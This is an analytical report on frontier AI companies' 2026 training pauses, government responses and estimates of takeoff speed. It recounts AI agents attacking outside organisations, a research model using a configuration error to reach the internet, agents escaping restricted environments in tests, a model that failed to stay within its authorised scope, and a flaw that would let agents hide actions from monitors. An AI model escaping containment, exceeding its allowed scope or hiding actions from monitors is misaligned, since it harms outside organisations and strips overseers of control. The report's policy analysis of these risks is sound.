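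Both companies paused after their models had attacked other organisations, which exposed the companies to lawsuits and angry customers. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company has much more reason to pause when another accident would harm the company itself. The summer's pauses are therefore weak evidence that either company would pause over a danger that fell mostly on other people, such as a slow loss of control over AI.

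### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI's safeguards failed again within weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and paused RL training and internal use of its frontier models.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

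Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, so the improvement in alignment hadn't carried over reliably to the next version.

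| What the company held back | Type | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on new models intended for release | Training | Two weeks | Resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Training | 39 days at most | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: Astra | Training and release | Under four weeks from 7 August | Released on 3 September |
| Anthropic: riskier RL environments | Training | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
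| Anthropic: its own tests of unreleased models | Testing | Brief | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Testing | Open-ended | No restart date given in August |
| OpenAI: RL and internal use of frontier models | Training and testing | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Open-ended | Shelved in late September |

Halting training directly delays the next model. A company that only withholds a release loses revenue, but it can keep advancing its research by using the model internally, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

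### Asking everyone to slow down

Employees of AI companies tried to make restraint collective in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, used the same phrase in August when she praised OpenAI's pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she said pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Under her definition, someone has to judge when the standards are met, and for now the company does. Several of the people who would have made that judgement at OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, had recently left.

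Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" at the end of August. Competition law is a real obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to delay their products. Verification matters because a company has more reason to stop if it expects the others to stop too, as in the moratorium game between states. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended, so no competitor could have responded by pausing at the same time.

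On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, while Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

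Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less enthusiastic. According to ETV Bharat, he implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of three writers who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, sounded more worried in November. In an essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that researchers would have to change course to prevent one.

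The use of outside evaluators spreads easily from one company to the next because they cost little and don't oblige anyone to stop. They can still be useful. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported finding new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. Evaluators who found something like this during a training run could warn the company, but they would need authority from a contract or a law to stop the run.

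### Whether the leaders want a slowdown for themselves

President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and blamed them on "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A more specific objection is that a slowdown benefits the companies that call for it, which is similar to David Sacks's later charge of "regulatory capture".

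The timing partly supports the objection. In the weeks before Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped work to repair their security. A company that has to stop anyway gains if its competitors stop too. Both companies also depend on customers who might prefer a supplier that talks openly about danger.

Commercial interest could explain almost any position. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies both trail the leaders. Musk would therefore gain from a rule that held the leaders back, but Zuckerberg might oppose the same rule because he hopes to catch up. The fact that someone benefits from a proposal is therefore weak evidence about whether it is a good one.

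The design of the rule matters more. If every developer has to hire the same number of auditors, the cost falls hardest on small companies. If the rule applies only above a certain level of capability, the leaders reach that level first and have to wait while others catch up. Amodei's interest in a slowdown would be a weaker objection to the second kind of rule, as long as Anthropic couldn't decide for itself when it had reached that level.

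### The White House accord

The government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications wherever the law allows, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

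iDNES.cz (2026), a Czech news site, lists the companies' four commitments:

- They will set up strong internal controls to monitor what their AI can do.
- They will create internal teams for this work.
- They will work with independent outside auditors.
- They will form an independent committee to oversee the teams that run the controls.

The companies also agreed to try to keep their AI from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, as had happened over the summer. None of the four commitments requires a company to pause or stay below a capability limit. Even if an auditor found that a model was dangerous, the company could still train a more powerful one.

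Trump called the accord morally binding, but it seems to have no legal force. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord law. That is hard to reconcile with Trump ruling out federal regulation of AI.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Ferguson's agency enforces competition law, so he could help the companies learn whether they can legally coordinate a pause. But the task force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in Cybernews'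 *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do. If the period began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. The task force will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents. Nothing published by October gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton has cited finance as a model, because regulators there worked with the industry to find ways to measure risk. Financial regulators can also order a bank to stop doing something dangerous, but neither the accord nor the task force includes such a power.

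Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a process for their controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The first deadline comes 93 days after the signing, long after the end of OpenAI's summer and September pauses.

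### Washington and Beijing

American companies also worry about Chinese competitors, which the accord doesn't cover. US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

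In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to use the dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up direct alerts for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but the news reports that followed mentioned no separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange took place.

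The main result was an understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. At the same summit, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

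Competition continued throughout. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. After the summit, Bessent said American AI companies had to keep their technological lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

A working incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had no government behind them, but if similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think Washington had ordered the attack. Washington could use the channel to warn Beijing quickly, but only if the American company noticed in time and told its government. The channel would not make it safer for one country's companies to pause, because neither government would learn through it whether the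 other's companies had also paused.

### What the pauses cost

Competitors released new models around the time of OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and 9to5Google published *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) on 30 September. Large models take months to develop, so neither company could have built its model in response to the pause. At most, a competitor might have brought forward a planned launch.

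The summer pauses gave rivals little chance to take advantage, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped some work after their July disclosures. OpenAI then released Astra, which came from its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The longest halt affected Astra's successors, so any loss would appear in those later models. GPT-6.1 Astra was late because OpenAI withheld it after testing, not because of the halt.

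The pauses were also short compared with the pace of progress. METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute are closer to four months. If the length doubles every T days, a complete halt of d days reduces it by a factor of 2^(d/T) compared with no halt.

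| Complete halt | Extra task length without the halt, doubling every four months | Extra task length without the halt, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 6% | 9% |
| 14 days | 8% | 12% |
| 39 days | 25% | 35% |
| 90 days | 67% | 102% |

The real losses were probably much smaller, because neither company stopped everything. Even the 39-day figure applies to only one training run, while others continued. The last row shows the longest pause that Amodei proposed in November. A company that stopped all progress for that long would lose roughly a whole doubling, and few companies would accept that unless their rivals had to do the same. The proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 would require years of delay.

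If a takeoff made AI progress 10 times faster, a company that paused for even two weeks would miss as much progress as it used to make in almost five months.

Toner's standard is whether a company had enough time to make its work safe. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later another model reached the internet. The first pause was therefore too short to secure all of OpenAI's research systems, although the company contained the second escape before it became an incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

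The September pause may have been too short as well. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness they found that affected its production safeguards. The two groups hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models.

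## How fast a takeoff would be

The downside of a pause depends on how much AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Most forecasters accept that this feedback exists but disagree about whether it gets stronger or weaker with each round. A small difference in its strength determines whether a takeoff lasts months or decades.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Each time better software doubles the amount of AI work a chip can do, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The larger workforce speeds up research, but improvements also get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first.

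Let r be the number of times software doubles when total research effort since the field began doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes just over four months and the third takes three. All the doublings, however many there are, fit within about 20 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

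| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 15.5 years | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 119% | 3.6 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 100% | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 71% | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) recounts a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the AI now thinks twice as fast, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. An infinite result means that something left out of the model must take over before the four years are up.

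He also warns that small changes near the borderline greatly alter how such loops behave, while measurements of AI ability are rough. In the table, a thousandfold gain takes 12 years if r is 0.8 and about three if it is 1.2, and nobody can measure r precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

### What happens when chips run short

The model ignores limits on compute. Twice as many AI researchers can't run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so at some point they have to wait for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several such bottlenecks. Research could also run short of data, of chips for training or for running the AI researchers, or of people if AI can't judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Each shortage reduces how much a better AI adds to research, which weakens the loop.

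The nine economists, two of them at METR, therefore expect spurts of progress that may not last. If training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Progress would then stall until someone improved the other process.

If chips for experiments became the main limit, progress would slow towards the pace at which companies could add chips. That pace is still fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. They also report that an attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce chips was inconclusive.

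Ord adds that the speed of a takeoff is limited by the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the loop from a better AI to the still better AI it helps to build. This can be seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model, months for a new training method, and decades for a new kind of chipmaking machine. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system and probably run out of gains quickly.

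With r at 2 and a first doubling of six months, the third doubling takes three months. If each doubling needed a full round of training, and a round took at least three months, software would keep doubling every three months. It would improve 16-fold each year, but progress would stop accelerating. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI replaces human researchers, settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off. He warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

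### Estimates from months to decades

The current dispute over takeoff speed goes back to *Takeoff speeds*, a February 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argued against expecting a sudden jump from unimpressive AI to overwhelming AI, because developers would first build slightly weaker systems that would already transform the economy. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output takes more than 20 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

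Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed of takeoff for *AI 2027* by asking how long each step would take human researchers without AI. They estimated that people would need 19 years to get from an AI that outdoes the best human researcher to one that is vastly better. If AI made research 25 times faster throughout, this step would take nine months. They expected it to take four months because the speedup would rise to 250 times along the way. Superintelligence would follow about five months later, after progress that would take human researchers another 95 years without AI.

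The nine-month figure is a median, and the uncertainty around it is enormous. For the last step, the 80% range runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million. Even at a multiplier of 2,000, a million years of work would take 500 years, so the range includes scenarios with almost no takeoff.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the first, AI improves only software; in the second, it also improves chip technology; and in the third, it also automates chip production. The software loop could start first and move fastest, but even if it were slow, an intelligence explosion could still happen later, once robots could build chip factories.

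Davidson told Transformer, in *When AI starts writing itself*, that fewer than 100 top human researchers may be driving the biggest AI innovations today. A company could instead run thousands or millions of AI researchers. His estimates include a possible thousandfold leap in AI capabilities within a year. The article also cites an estimate, from research based on interviews with AI researchers, that the pace of progress would increase by a factor of 2 to 20.

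In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the idea of a fast takeoff. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up all the others, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth. He also points to tasks such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains in performance.

The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which gives an r of roughly 5. If AI could do all of the research without other bottlenecks, progress would accelerate even though ideas were getting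 harder to find.

Ord's work also weakens the chess argument. Chess ratings are usually logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad's point about slow steps holds up better because it doesn't depend on the scale used to measure progress. Chip shortages and training times are examples of this kind of delay.

| Estimate | Duration | Main bottleneck | Main evidence |
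|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | About nine months from the best AI researcher to superintelligence | Chips for experiments | Their own estimates of how long people would need |
| Davidson | Possibly a thousandfold gain in a year | Chips, then factories | The number of AI researchers that chips could run |
| Christiano in 2018 | Several years | Each system is only a little better than the last | How earlier technologies developed |
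| Ord | No date: acceleration, then fast steady growth, then a plateau | The shortest possible round of improvement | The mathematics of feedback loops |
| Thorstad | No explosion | Harder ideas, slow steps and physical limits | Past research on chips and other technologies |

According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, takeoff would be gradual and last decades only if a lack of compute slowed AI research and if regulation and construction times slowed AI's spread through the economy.

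*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, as it had been in every edition of the survey since 2016.

### What companies and outsiders have measured

By late 2026, evidence on takeoff speed was available from inside the AI companies. The companies reported most of it themselves, and they benefit from looking fast to investors and safe to regulators.

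| Measurement | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as much | Anthropic |
| Share of research decisions on which Claude beat Anthropic's researchers, April 2026 | 64% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity with AI, spring 2026 | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| The same, October 2026 | About 12 times | Anthropic's staff, reported by METR |
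| Speed-up in Anthropic's progress, from two system cards in autumn 2026 | At least 1.5 times, then about 1.7 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding AI, over six months | 100 times as large | OpenAI |
| Daily AI spending by the median OpenAI researcher, February to late August 2026 | From almost nothing to about $600 | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity with AI, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | METR |
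| Speed-up in Anthropic's progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times | METR, using Anthropic's data |

Cunningham and colleagues collected several of these figures, and Willison (2026) reproduced OpenAI's spending chart. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi compared the system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The spending figure shows how much AI the researchers use, but not how much they gain from it.

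Individual workers report much larger gains than the company as a whole achieves, which can happen when AI speeds up only some of the work. If AI makes 45% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes only 1.7 times faster.

The last measurement in the table is the best one. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, unreleased models and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast, and METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

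METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. People still led the research, mostly using AI as an assistant. When progress is 1.9 times as fast, a three-month lead amounts to almost six months of progress at the old pace.

METR listed reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index it used favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the review.

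Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave legislators relying on METR's judgement and on Anthropic's decision to give METR access.

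Anthropic's own published estimates were below a doubling. Its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy.

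### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that AI research will keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated what that would take, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI into one score. They estimate that r is about 1, because both software efficiency and research effort had been roughly tripling each year. At that value, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much work as the last.

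Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself without extra people or chips, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. Each doubling of software efficiency would then make research only about one and a half times as productive, so the next doubling would take longer.

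The 9% figure may be too high because it relies on staff estimates that the economists consider too high. But it is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising. The later estimate of 12 times can't simply replace the 4 in their calculation, because the staff were using newer models with higher scores. METR also called such polls very weak evidence.

Even a loop that fades can make progress much faster. If each improvement leads to another 60% as large, the total gain is 2.5 times the original improvement. METR's near-doubling is therefore compatible with a loop still too weak to sustain itself.

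*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When it is above 1, the effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, much as an epidemic can start growing while cases are still rare.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Naam wrote before METR's report and said he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

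One public test supports the sceptics. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up an already highly optimised version, and they contributed little. At the human rate, $10,000 of work would have made training about 4% faster.

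*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that picks apples. The robot clears the low branches quickly, but its speed there is a poor guide to how soon it will reach the high ones. The test is only partly informative about AI companies, however, because they have stronger unreleased models and far more compute. And by November, a METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the research abilities of public models were rising rapidly too.

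Two of the economists gave several reasons in a note for METR (2026) why any acceleration might fizzle out, but they didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Forecasts after METR's report

The AI Futures Project has revised its *AI 2027* forecast in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier models had, partly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. The group also graded its scenario and found that progress had been slower than predicted.

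After METR's report, Lifland moved his median for an AI that outdoes the best human researchers from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi quotes the group's new view that this AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The group's forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. If METR is right, they said, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given this speedup about a 4% chance.

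Christiano's change is at least as striking, given his role in the original dispute. In November he predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. He had expected weaker AI to give the world years of warning, and he now thinks most of that time may be gone. His new forecast doesn't refute his 2018 argument, which was about how gradual the approach would be.

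The new forecasts rely heavily on one year of mostly secret data from one company, so a forecast that moves by three years after one report could move back after the next. thezvi considers 2027 a realistic date for AI that can fully automate AI research but puts the chance below 50%.

### What each speed leaves time for

The US government's fastest tool is an order from the executive branch, like the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, though the executive branch may lack the power to halt training. Congress can pass an emergency law in weeks, as it did with the Patriot Act, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The EU's AI Act took more than three years. New START, a nuclear treaty between two countries with decades of experience in arms control, took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to enter into force.

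| Length of takeoff | Executive order | Statute | Treaty | US national elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | Yes | An emergency law | Only if diplomats have prepared it | None or one |
| Three years | Yes | A detailed law, if work starts early | A narrow one | One or two |
| Twenty years | Yes | Several laws, with revisions | A broad one, with inspections | Ten |

A nine-month takeoff that began at a random time would have about a 38% chance of including a national election. If it began in mid-2027, the president and Congress already in office would make every decision.

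Governments would have less time than the table suggests, because they would first have to notice that a takeoff had begun. METR needed 11 weeks, more than a quarter of nine months, inside Anthropic to measure the speed-up. Permanent monitoring would be quicker, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long each round of improvement takes.

A presidential order could also gain time for slower measures. If it halted training for 90 days and companies obeyed, Congress would have time to pass an emergency law. Ninety days would be too short for a treaty unless the two governments had already agreed on most of the text and built the equipment to verify compliance.
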